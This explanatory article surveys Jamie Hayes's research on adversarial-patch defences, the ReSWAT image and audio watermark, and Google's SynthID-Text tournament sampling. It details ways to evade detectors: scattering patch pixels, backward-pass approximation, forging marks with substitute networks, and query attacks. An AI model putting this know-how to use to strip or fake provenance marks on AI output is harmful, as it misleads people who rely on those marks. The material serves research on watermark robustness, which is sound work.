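# Jamie Hayes's work on watermarking and the provenance of AI-generated content

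## What is a digital watermark, and what did Hayes's 2018 paper show about removing one?

Jamie Hayes is a researcher at Google DeepMind who works on digital watermarks and attacks against them. He wrote his first papers on the subject while at University College London. He later contributed to SynthID, which Google uses to watermark images, video and text from its generative AI models.

### Watermarks and detectors

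A digital watermark is a signal added to content so that a program, called a detector, can recognise it later. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo on a stock photograph, but Gowal and Kohli (2023) point out in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* that basic editing can crop out a small one. Invisible watermarks change the pixels or the choice of words too slightly for a person to notice. The simplest, called zero-bit watermarks, are only present or absent. Others carry a payload, a message of several bits that can identify details such as the model that made an image. Both kinds have to survive transformations, which are later changes to the content such as cropping or compression.

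Developers usually watermark AI output to establish its provenance, or where it came from. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, stress that this is a different task from detecting AI-generated content in general. A watermark detector checks for a known signal that the producer added deliberately. A classifier for unmarked text relies only on statistical differences between human and machine writing, and Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, warn that these may shrink as language models improve. Such classifiers also do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. Even a reliable classifier would not necessarily identify the model responsible. Watermarks exist only where the producer added them, so a negative result does not prove that a person made the content.

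A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked content that it detects, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly flags as marked. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a TPR means little without the FPR. Dathathri and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of unmarked texts score above it, then count how many marked texts do. At that rate, a million unmarked texts would produce 10,000 false alarms.

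An attacker may deliberately cause a watermark detector to make errors, either by removing a watermark or by forgery, which means making content from elsewhere pass as if it came from the marked source. Both attacks resemble adversarial examples in machine learning, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a neural network misclassifies them. Quiring, Arp and Rieck explain the parallel in *Forgotten Siblings*. A watermark detector is a classifier because it sorts content into two classes, marked and unmarked. To fool an image classifier *f*, an attacker looks for the smallest change *t* to an image *x* such that *f*(*x* + *t*) is the label the attacker wants. To remove a watermark, the attacker looks for the smallest *t* such that the detector's output *g*(*x* + *t*) is "unmarked". These are the same optimisation problem, and Quiring and colleagues showed that attacks and defences carry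 over from one field to the other. Their analysis concerns black-box attackers, who see only a system's outputs, rather than white-box attackers, who have the full model.

### Hayes's part in the research

Hayes was the first of two authors on a 2017 paper about hidden messages and the only author of *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018). He was also the first author, with Dvijotham and four others, of *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (2020), which presented ReSWAT, a method for marks that survive editing.

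When SynthID's image watermark launched, Gowal and Kohli named Hayes among six people who made key research and engineering contributions to it. His role in the text watermark looks smaller. He is eleventh of 24 authors on the paper by Dathathri and colleagues, and the acknowledgements in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) list him under "technical input and feedback", not among the leads or key contributors. On the 2025 image paper he is one of nine core contributors, listed in random order.

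Hayes and Danezis's 2017 paper, *Generating steganographic images via adversarial training*, is about steganography, the practice of hiding the existence of a message. A watermark's existence, by contrast, can be public knowledge. Hayes and Danezis trained three neural networks together. "Alice" hid a message in an image, "Bob" recovered it, and "Eve" tried to tell altered images from untouched ones, which pushed Alice to hide messages better. At 0.4 bits of message per pixel, a separately trained detector still spotted the altered images at rates of 83% to 95%. *SteganoGAN* (2019) reports in its review of the field that the method worked only on images of a fixed size, and that Zhu and colleagues reused the method's loss functions, the quantities that training minimises, in a 2018 system with a different architecture. Gowal and colleagues count that system among the deep-learning methods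 that revived invisible watermarking.

### A patch as the attacker's watermark

Hayes's 2018 paper, written for a workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, is about protecting image classifiers and does not deal with AI-generated content. At the time, most research on adversarial examples dealt with faint noise spread over a whole image, but two groups had just tried visible noise confined to a small area.

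In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a sticker that makes an image classifier mislabel a scene. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the patch work in scenes the attacker had never seen, they optimised it over many images at random positions, sizes and rotations, maximising the average log-probability of the target label. Working across scenes requires a larger patch, which has to cover about 10% of an image to succeed in about 90% of cases.

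Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, made a classifier mislabel an image by altering only 2% of the pixels, none of them on the main object. Each step of their attack raises the score of the target class and lowers that of the class currently on top. The basic form fits the noise to a single image and location, and moving the noise by one pixel brought the original label back. Karmon and colleagues also made versions that work across images and positions, but Hayes tested the basic form.

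Hayes treated the patch as a watermark on the picture. Defending against it then means removing the watermark, which image restoration tools could already do by inpainting, or filling in damaged areas. Hayes cites an earlier version of the paper by Quiring and colleagues for the connection, but he swaps the roles, so the attacker adds the mark and the defender removes it. The standard for success is looser than in restoration, because the classifier only has to give the repaired image its original label again, and the image doesn't have to look convincing to people.

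### Removal when the location is known

In the easier of Hayes's two settings, the "non-blind" one, the defender knows which pixels the patch covers. Hayes used an inpainting method by Alexandru Telea, which he chose for speed over visual quality. It starts at the edge of the damaged region. For a missing pixel *u*, each known neighbour *v* supplies an estimate: its own value *I*(*v*), corrected by the local slope of the image, ∇*I*(*v*), over the distance between the two. The new value is a weighted average of these estimates:

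*I*(*u*) = Σ *w*(*u*, *v*) [*I*(*v*) + ∇*I*(*v*)(*u* − *v*)] / Σ *w*(*u*, *v*)

The procedure then moves inward, treating the pixels it has just filled as known, until the hole is closed.

Hayes tested it on 400 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with three classifiers: VGG-19, ResNet-101 and Inception-V3. Against targeted LaVAN attacks (those aiming for a particular wrong label) that covered 2% of the image, inpainting restored the right label in about 98% to 99% of cases, within roughly a hundredth of a second. Larger patches are harder to repair because inpainting has to fill in more of the image. For patches covering a quarter of the image, Hayes reports success in "over 68%" of cases. That is true for LaVAN, where the rates range from 68.5% to 71.5%, but several of the Adversarial Patch results are lower, with the worst at about 44% on ResNet-101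 and Inception-V3.

### Removal when the defender has to find the patch

A real attacker will not reveal where the patch is, so Hayes also built a "blind" defence. It uses a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influenced the classifier's output. The influential pixels in an ordinary photograph tend to be scattered, but Hayes observed that a patch produces a dense cluster of them, because the false label depends almost entirely on that small area.

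The defence first classifies the image and computes the saliency map for the resulting label. Hayes used guided backpropagation, a technique that traces influence backwards through the network and discards negative signals. The defence keeps the pixels above a threshold, then uses two standard operations, erosion and dilation, to fill small holes and merge close neighbours into solid regions. It drops any region below a minimum area, treats what remains as the suspected patch, and blanks it out before classifying the image again. Unlike the non-blind version, it does not paint anything into the gap.

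The table below shows the share of successful attacks on VGG-19 that the blind defence undid. The targeted attacks had to make the model at least 90% confident in the false label.

| Share of image covered | LaVAN, targeted | LaVAN, non-targeted | Adversarial Patch (toaster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.0% | 63.0% | 95.9% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 67.2% | 30.1% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 15.3% | 13.6% | 9.0% |

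The defence does poorly against non-targeted attacks because they stop as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer, and an attack that barely succeeds leaves only a faint trace in the saliency map. An attack that drives the classifier to 90% confidence is easier to detect.

Researchers already disagreed about how far a patch dominates the gradients. Brown and colleagues thought their patch worked because it was far more salient to a network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues examined the gradient changes needed to restore the correct label and found considerable activity outside the patch; in some images the patch barely showed up. Their finding does not contradict Hayes's 98.0%, because they used a different measure and a different network, but it suggests that patches often, but not always, produce a dense cluster.

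The defence also damages clean images. VGG-19's accuracy on them fell from 74.2% to 65.4%, about the level of VGG-11, a much shallower network of the same family. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) explained that when there is no patch, the saliency map highlights the object itself, so the defence blanks out part of it. They ran Hayes's method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, and clean accuracy dropped from 75.61% to 52.77%. With a LaVAN patch on 2% of the image, accuracy was 67.70%, so the defended classifier did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Naseer and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but they still ranked Hayes's second against LaVAN patches.

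### An attacker who knows about the defence

All these figures come from attacks that did not account for the defence. Hayes then considered an attacker who knows the method but has to estimate its settings, such as the minimum area, by trial. Running the old attack against the defended classifier fails because the defence blanks out the patch as soon as it is dense enough to cross the area threshold, leaving the attacker with no further signal about how to improve it. Hayes found that this often happened well before the classifier reached the target label. He concluded that an attacker limited to a small region could not evade the defence.

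The defence was easy to evade without that limit. Hayes let the attacker change the same number of pixels, 2% of the image, but scatter them over a wider area. The modified attack picks pixels at random and then thins out any clumps, so that no region is large enough to trigger the blanking. The defence undid 98.0% of successful attacks when the pixels formed a compact patch, 91.2% when they could lie anywhere within 5% of the image, 29.9% within 25%, and 4.6% over the whole image. Scattering the pixels over the whole image also fooled the undefended classifier more often than the compact patch did (80.5% of the time against 71.1%). Hayes took this case seriously because someone who sends a picture to an online classification service controls every pixel and has no reason to change only one corner.

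His claim about the confined attacker did not hold up either. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, also used VGG-19 and kept the patch in a small square at the corner of the image. They got past the blanking step using backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the defence normally when classifying the image, but treats it as changing nothing when calculating how to adjust the pixels. This restores the signal that Hayes's attacker needed but lacked. With a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 2% of the image, the defended classifier was right 56% of the time against an ordinary attack and 13% against this one. With a 60 by 60 patch, the figures were 45% and 5%.

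Chiang and colleagues assumed a better-informed attacker who knows the defence in full, but this difference matters little because Hayes himself had shown that an attacker can estimate the hidden settings. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described the same technique earlier in 2018, in a paper that Hayes cites as a warning about other people's defences.

The main lesson is that a defence has to withstand a determined attacker who knows about it. Naseer and colleagues had tested their rival method against the same trick and reported that it held up well. Chiang and colleagues broke it anyway by including its smoothing step in their calculation, which cut accuracy under a 42 by 42 patch from 78% to 14%. This pushed some researchers towards certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) offers such a guarantee,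 and criticises Hayes's defence on the grounds that any attack that evades his rule for finding the patch could defeat the whole defence.

Like Hayes's defence, the one in *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) assumes that patch pixels have unusual influence. It suppresses the most important internal features without locating the patch. The nearly invisible patches of *IAP* (2025) defeated all six defences they were tested against, including one listed as "DW", the usual abbreviation for Hayes's. When *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences under attacks designed around them, one called PAD stayed fairly robust while another, SAC, was easily defeated. Watermark detectors also need testing against attacks designed around them, because those built on neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which Gowal and colleagues list among the ways to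 remove or fake a watermark.

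## How can a detector learn to recognise a mark after an image or recording has been edited?

Adversarial examples can serve as watermarks, although they also threaten watermark detectors. Hayes used this idea in ReSWAT (Resilient Signal Watermarking via Adversarial Training), a 2020 method he developed at DeepMind with Dvijotham, Yutian Chen, Sander Dieleman, Pushmeet Kohli and Norman Casagrande. ReSWAT is a zero-bit watermark for images and audio. It is post-hoc, meaning that it is added after the content is made, so it works on photographs as well as AI output.

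Hayes and colleagues had in mind an organisation that releases images or recordings to the public and later wants to know whether someone used them to make a deepfake. By then someone may have cropped or rotated the material or added noise to it, and many watermarks do not survive these edits.

### What counts as resilient

A scheme has two parts. The marking routine *W* takes a signal *s* and returns a marked version *W*(*s*). The detector *D* answers 1 for "marked" and 0 for "unmarked". The scheme is resilient to a set of transformations 𝒯 if, with high probability for signals from the source in question,

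*D*(*T*(*W*(*s*))) = 1 and *D*(*T*(*s*)) = 0, for every *T* in 𝒯.

The first condition requires the mark to survive every edit in the set 𝒯. The second requires that no edit in 𝒯 makes an unmarked signal look marked. The definition does not cover edits outside 𝒯.

### One network for marking and detecting

ReSWAT's detector is a neural network *f*, with adjustable weights θ. To mark a signal, the method looks for a small change δ that makes the detector as sure as possible that the signal is marked:

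minimise ℓ(*f*(*s* + δ), 1), with no element of δ larger than ε

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the detector's output moves away from the desired one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with a cap of ε = 5/255 each value can change by at most five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Hayes and colleagues capped the change to each value because this spreads the mark over the whole image, so an attacker who blacks out one area doesn't remove the rest of the mark.

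The search uses projected gradient descent. At each step, the program calculates how changing each pixel value would affect the loss, adjusts every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and pulls back any that have exceeded the cap. ReSWAT takes five steps. This "friendly" adversary helps the detector succeed, using the same calculation an attacker would run to make a classifier fail.

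This is why ReSWAT needs only one network, the detector, whose gradient shows how to write a mark that it will recognise. In *HiDDeN*, Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) trained two networks, an encoder to write a message and a decoder to read it, with "noise layers" between them that cropped, blurred or compressed the image. Once trained, their encoder marks an image in a single pass, whereas ReSWAT has to run a new optimisation for each image. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021), which also optimises each image separately, lists the computation this takes as a drawback. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that most newer schemes need only one pass after a computationally intensive round of training.

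Others had marked images this way before Hayes and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues mention an earlier scheme that used gradient descent for encoding, and Vukotić, Chappelier and Furon (2020), in *Are Classification Deep Neural Networks Good for Blind Image Watermarking?*, tried networks built for image classification. ReSWAT trains its detector specifically to recognise marks after editing.

### Training the detector on edited copies

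The full training objective combines the marking step with the two conditions in the definition:

minimise over θ and δ: E [ max over *T* of ℓ(*f*(*T*(*s* + δ)), 1) + ℓ(*f*(*T*(*s*)), 0) ]

E stands for the average over training signals. For each signal, training looks for the edit on which the detector performs worst, then adjusts the weights so that the detector does better on both the marked and the unmarked copy. Checking every possible edit is impossible, so ReSWAT tries a few random ones and uses the worst. Using 25 random edits per step instead of one made a detector for small images more resistant to noise, but training took about five times as long.

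The approach resembles expectation over transformation, a technique from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the image turns slightly or the camera moves. Athalye and colleagues therefore optimised theirs over many random transformations, and produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. They left the classifier unchanged, whereas ReSWAT also trains the detector.

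A simplified detector shows why the edits have to be part of training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the detector's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and suppose that each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. To mark the image, raise every value with a positive weight by 5/255 and lower every value with a negative weight by the same amount. All the contributions push the score up:

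150,528 × 0.001 × 5/255 ≈ 2.95

Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, nearly 13 times the size of the mark at each pixel. Some of it pushes the score up and some pushes it down, so most of it cancels, and its typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 0.25 ≈ 0.10

Visible noise therefore barely changes the score. Rotation affects it far more because it moves each part of the mark to a pixel with a different weight. If the weights follow no regular pattern, about half of the contributions now change the score in the wrong direction, and the shift of 2.95 shrinks to roughly 0.01 in either direction. The mark is still in the picture at nearly full strength, but it no longer lines up with the weights. Training on rotated copies penalises this failure, which pushes a neural network towards patterns it can recognise at any angle.

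### Results on images

For the main tests, Hayes and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet152, as a detector for ImageNet photographs. During training, they edited the images by adding noise, rotating them by up to 90 degrees either way, cropping them, flipping them horizontally and changing their brightness. Detectors trained on all of these edits combined were more robust than those trained on one random edit at a time.

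All the ImageNet detectors classified 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked test images without an error. This result only suggests that the false positive rate is below roughly 0.03%, because a detector with that rate would still make no errors on 10,000 unmarked images about one time in twenty.

The main comparison was with a scheme that Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas described in *Broken Arrows* (2008), with a false alarm probability below 3 in a million. Contestants in the second edition of the BOWS ("Break Our Watermarking System") contest tried to break this scheme, though Hayes and colleagues mistakenly write that it won. As Gesny and Giboulot (2026) explain in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, the scheme uses secret directions to convert an image into a list of numbers, or vector. It marks the image by pushing that vector deep inside a cone around a secret axis,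 and the detector measures the angle between the vector and the axis. An unmarked image's vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the designers can calculate how often one will land inside a cone by accident. ReSWAT has no such formula, so its owner can only estimate the FPR by testing.

Hayes and colleagues strengthened each watermark until its detector was right more than 99% of the time after a given edit, then measured how much the watermark had changed the image. ReSWAT and Broken Arrows needed about the same amount of distortion to withstand noise. Against cropping and rotation, ReSWAT needed very little, while Broken Arrows failed unless the distortion was large. ReSWAT had trained on those two edits, which Broken Arrows was never able to withstand, so its advantage is limited to them. Gesny and Giboulot later compared Broken Arrows with two newer neural watermarks,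 Video Seal and TrustMark. They found that the neural methods were not significantly more robust, but they did not test cropping or rotation.

In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues took a detector trained on ImageNet photographs and marked 500 images from BigGAN, an image generator. After noise, rotation and cropping, the detector found every marked image but wrongly flagged 1.2% of unmarked ones, about 40 times the bound from the clean test. The detection rate suggests that a detector trained on photographs can also protect generated pictures, though the marks were fairly strong. The marked images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.82, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.99 for the faintest marks in the paper's tests on small images.

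### Results on speech

The method also works for sound with few changes. Hayes and colleagues trained a detector on a private collection of speech clips lasting 1 to 10 seconds. It works from a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch over time. They used a version of the spectrogram that gradients can pass through, so the marking step could alter the raw waveform. During training, they lowered the cap ε slightly whenever the detector was getting everything right, which pushed the watermark towards the quietest level that still worked.

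The final detector recognised all 200 marked test clips. Its accuracy stayed above 99% when up to 78% of a clip was silent, or when a clip started from a different point and wrapped around. A watermark 12 times stronger tolerated larger shifts in pitch, but added a faint background hiss.

Listeners rated the unmarked clips at 4.595 out of 5 on average and the marked ones at 4.530. The gap is tiny, but with about 2,000 ratings it is probably not due to chance, if the spreads given with these scores (0.576 and 0.530) are standard deviations. In a second test, people heard both versions of a clip, and over 80% rated their quality as the same.

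### Carrying a payload

ReSWAT can also carry a message if the detector gives one output per bit and the marking step pushes each output towards the intended bit. Hayes and colleagues compared it with HiDDeN and the method in *Distortion Agnostic Deep Watermarking* (2020), using 30-bit messages in images of 128 by 128 pixels. With ε = 0.03, ReSWAT recovered at least 80% of the bits even under heavy blur, where the other two recovered less than 65% and random guessing would get 50%.

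The comparison slightly favours ReSWAT. Hayes and colleagues describe the image quality as approximately equal, but ReSWAT's was the lowest at 30.5 decibels, against 32.3 for HiDDeN and 33.7 for *Distortion Agnostic Deep Watermarking*. The 3.2-decibel gap between the lowest and highest means ReSWAT had about twice the squared error. With a fainter watermark (ε = 0.01, 40.2 decibels), ReSWAT still beat *Distortion Agnostic Deep Watermarking* at every level of blur, but beat HiDDeN only when the blur was strong. An accuracy of 80% leaves six of the 30 bits wrong, so the message would need error correction to be reliable.

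### Edits that were not in training

An attacker can choose an edit that the designers never thought of. To test this, Hayes and colleagues used a strong watermark (ε = 20/255) and trained seven detectors on Cifar10, a collection of tiny images, leaving a different edit out of training each time. For each edit, the table gives the accuracy of the detector that did not train on it, measured on 20,000 images. Half of the images were marked, so guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the six detectors that did train on the edit.

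| Edit | Left out of training | Included in training (lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 65.20% | 99.33% |
| JPEG compression | 67.03% | 89.63% |
| Blur | 73.52% | 99.95% |
| Gaussian noise | 99.71% | 99.74% |
| Cropping | 99.78% | 99.99% |
| Brightness | 99.84% | 99.94% |
| Contrast | 99.98% | 99.97% |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that ReSWAT is robust to edits it was not trained on. This holds for four of the seven edits. On the other three, the detector did better than chance but got between a quarter and a third of the images wrong. The detector trained without blur had the lowest JPEG score in the last column, perhaps because both edits remove fine detail and training on one helps with the other.

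JPEG matters most in practice because so many photographs online use the format, yet it was not among the edits in the main ImageNet tests. It is also awkward to train on, because gradients cannot pass through its rounding step. In HiDDeN, Zhu and colleagues had trained on smooth approximations of JPEG instead, and their system then handled real JPEG compression. *Distortion Agnostic Deep Watermarking* warned in January 2020 that methods trained on specific distortions may generalise poorly to unknown ones.

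### A guarantee for very small changes

Tests can only show that particular edits failed to remove a watermark. For a firmer result, Hayes and colleagues used randomized smoothing, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The detector classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ, and the majority answer wins. If the detector gives that answer with a probability of at least *p*, then no change to the image smaller than

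*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the majority. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99865, for example, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 3 and *R* is 1.5. The size of a change here is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Hayes and colleagues ran this on 200 marked ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The detector still classified nearly all the images as marked under any change smaller than about 1.5. A detector trained without edited images could withstand only much smaller changes.

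A radius of 1.5 is small for a photograph. Spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, it changes each by about one brightness step out of 255, while the watermark in this test could change each by up to 20. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows changes of 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. Cropping or rotating a picture usually changes its pixel values by far more than either radius allows, so the guarantee does not cover these edits. It also applies only to the majority vote, not to a detector run once on each image.

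### Forgery and what the attacker knows

In classical watermarking, only someone who holds a secret key can make a valid mark. In ReSWAT, the trained detector serves as the key. An attacker without it could train a substitute and use it to make marks that might also fool the original detector, since adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

Hayes and colleagues tested this with 20 substitutes that shared the real detector's design and training data but had different random starting weights. When the forged marks were strong (a structural similarity of 0.60), the detector accepted nearly 50% of them. The team then changed the marking step so that the real detector had to classify a mark as "marked" while five others classified it as "unmarked", and trained a new detector with these marks. This cut the acceptance rate to below 20%, but a rate close to that would still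 be too high for people to treat a positive result as proof of where an image came from.

The forger in this test knew the network's design, the algorithms, the settings and the exact training set. Hayes and colleagues otherwise assumed a weak attacker, who does not have both marked and unmarked copies of the same content, cannot collect unlimited marked content, and cannot see the detector's answers. They argue that an organisation can prevent unlimited collection by limiting how much anyone may request.

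According to *Better security levels for broken arrows* (2010), the Broken Arrows watermarking scheme proved very robust in the first stage of the BOWS contest, but in later stages attackers saw many pictures marked with the same key and found security flaws. An organisation that publishes its marked images widely would have trouble preventing attackers from seeing many of them.

Hayes and colleagues relaxed the third condition in a small additional test, which let an attacker query the detector 10 or 100 times. In the examples they show, the attacker still had to add a lot of noise to hide a mark. Extra queries did not help much with this, but they made it easier to get an unmarked image accepted as marked. Gesny and Giboulot allowed 2,000 queries in their tests and found Video Seal and TrustMark far easier to defeat than Broken Arrows.

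An attacker who obtains ReSWAT's detector needs no queries, because the gradient used to write the mark can also be used to erase it or add it to any other image. Hayes's 2018 defence had already shown how badly a method can perform once attackers know how it works. The detector therefore has to stay private, so the public cannot check images independently. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved that a scheme can in theory be robust, impossible to forge and open to public checking, but found that no existing scheme is all three and that deep learning cannot yet achieve parts of theirs.

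## How does SynthID-Text mark the output of a language model?

ReSWAT marks an image by changing its pixel values too slightly for anyone to see. Text can't be marked this way because language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replacing one token with another is always visible. Some watermarks edit finished text by swapping synonyms or inserting special Unicode characters, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that this can leave noticeable traces. Their method, SynthID-Text, is a generative watermark, which means it works while the model is writing, by changing how a program picks each token from the model's options.

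Google DeepMind credits Sumanth Dathathri and Pushmeet Kohli with leading the project, to which Hayes contributed technical input and feedback.

### How the tournament chooses a token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" are likely to follow, and readers will hardly care which one the program picks. SynthID-Text replaces only the random pick, so the model needs no retraining.

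The method has a seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. The seed generator puts the last four tokens and a secret key through a hash function to produce a seed, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. A second hash uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary *m* values, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dathathri and colleagues call these g-values. Only someone with the key can predict these values or recalculate them later.

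The sampling algorithm, Tournament sampling, uses the g-values to choose each token through a knockout competition. It draws 2^*m* candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the token with the higher first g-value in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares their second g-values. After *m* rounds, or layers, one token is left, and the program adds it to the text.

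With three layers, the tournament has eight candidates. Most of the paper's experiments use 30 layers, which would mean more than a billion candidates for every token. A program can avoid drawing them by calculating each token's chance of winning directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If *p*(*w*) is a token's probability before the layer and *g*(*w*) is its g-value, its probability afterwards is

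*p*′(*w*) = *p*(*w*) [1 + *g*(*w*) − *r*]

where *r* is the combined probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. The program applies the rule once per layer, then draws a single token from the result.

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate the g-values of its tokens, which doesn't require running the language model. The simplest scoring function averages these values. The average is higher in marked text than in unmarked text, where it is close to 0.5 because the writer's choices didn't depend on the key.

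### An example with two tokens

Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 0.5 and the tournament has one layer. If "grey" has a g-value of 1 and "overcast" has 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast". That happens a quarter of the time, so the probability of "grey" rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The table shows the four equally likely ways the key could assign the g-values.

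| g-value of "grey" | g-value of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" | Average g-value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average over all four | | 0.50 | 0.625 |

On average over random keys, "grey" still appears half the time, matching its probability under the model. Dathathri and colleagues call this property single-token non-distortion. The watermark is the accompanying rise in the expected score, from 0.5 to 0.625.

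### Why predictable text carries almost no mark

The size of the difference depends on how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) gives the expected score for a layer as (3 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the collision probability, the chance that two draws from the model give the same token. For an even split between two tokens, *C* is 0.5 and the score is 0.625. If one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, *C* is about 0.98 and the score is only about 0.505, because nearly every match is between two copies of the same token and the g-values rarely affect which token wins.

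A detector can still detect a weak mark if it has enough text, but it may need a lot. With one layer and a false positive rate of 1%, the average marked text reaches the detection threshold after about 87 tokens if the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, but after about 55,000 if one of the two always has a 99% probability.

All generative watermarks depend on entropy, which is high when the model has many good options for the next token. Google DeepMind gives "What is the capital of France?" and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem as examples of prompts that leave little room for a watermark. Anthropic adds computer code, where often only one token will work, and proofreading, where the model chooses only the few words it corrects. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on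 human feedback can reduce entropy further. Text may therefore become harder to watermark as models improve.

Extra layers provide more evidence from each token, but each one reduces the remaining entropy. In the example above, the expected g-value is 0.625 in the first layer and about 0.609 in a second. After enough layers, only one token has any real chance of winning, and further layers add no evidence.

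### What non-distortion covers

The guarantee for a single token holds on average over random seeds, but the same four tokens and the same key always give the same seed. If the key makes "grey" more likely after a certain phrase, it will do so every time that phrase comes up. In a long answer, this could make the model repeat itself in loops. SynthID-Text therefore records which four-token contexts it has already used and skips the watermark whenever one comes up again. This rule, called repeated context masking, extends the non-distortion guarantee from a single token to a whole response.

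In most of the experiments, the memory lasts for only one response. If a hundred people ask the same question, the same tokens get an advantage at the start of every answer, so the answers vary less. A longer memory would reduce this effect, but it would leave more text unmarked and take more computation. *MirrorMark* (2026) notes that the main rival scheme, by Scott Aaronson, always picks the same token for the same prompt and key, while SynthID-Text still chooses partly at random, which preserves more variety.

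Developers who value detection over quality can put more than two candidates in each match. This strengthens the watermark but breaks the guarantee even for single tokens. Gemini uses the non-distortionary version.

### Tests of text quality

Google tested the watermark on real users before adopting it. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

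The 20 million figure includes responses that nobody rated, and the rates are shares of the feedback users gave. Such ratings would reveal a watermark that made answers noticeably worse, but not one that reduced variety, because a user who rates one answer doesn't see what other people received. *Claude now watermarks its text*, an article on the research group blog Blopig, suggests measuring the effect for scientific work that generates many candidates from one prompt, such as sequences to score.

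Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller controlled test with Gemma 7B-IT, one of Google's open models. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side for grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and had no significant preference on any of the five. The marked text also showed no loss on automated benchmarks.

### Detection rates

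For the detection tests, the team prompted Gemma and Mistral models with questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions that call for explanations several sentences long. The unmarked texts were human answers to ELI5 questions. All the watermarks compared used the same seed generator and masking rule, so any difference came from how they picked tokens.

The non-distortionary scheme used for comparison was Gumbel sampling, which Aaronson proposed in 2022. It gives each token a pseudorandom number *u* between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate at every text length shown. For 400-token answers from Gemma 7B, at a false positive rate of 1%, Omidi and colleagues report detection rates of 85% for SynthID-Text and 73% for Gumbel sampling. The gap was widest when the model's temperature, which controls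 how varied its output is, was low. At higher temperatures, the two schemes performed about equally.

The distortionary version was tested against Soft Red List, a method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Soft Red List uses the seed to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens and makes the green ones more likely. The detector counts the green tokens. In one of that paper's examples, a person would have used about 9 green tokens by chance, and the marked text had 28. On 200-token texts, SynthID-Text had much higher detection rates than Soft Red List for the same loss of quality.

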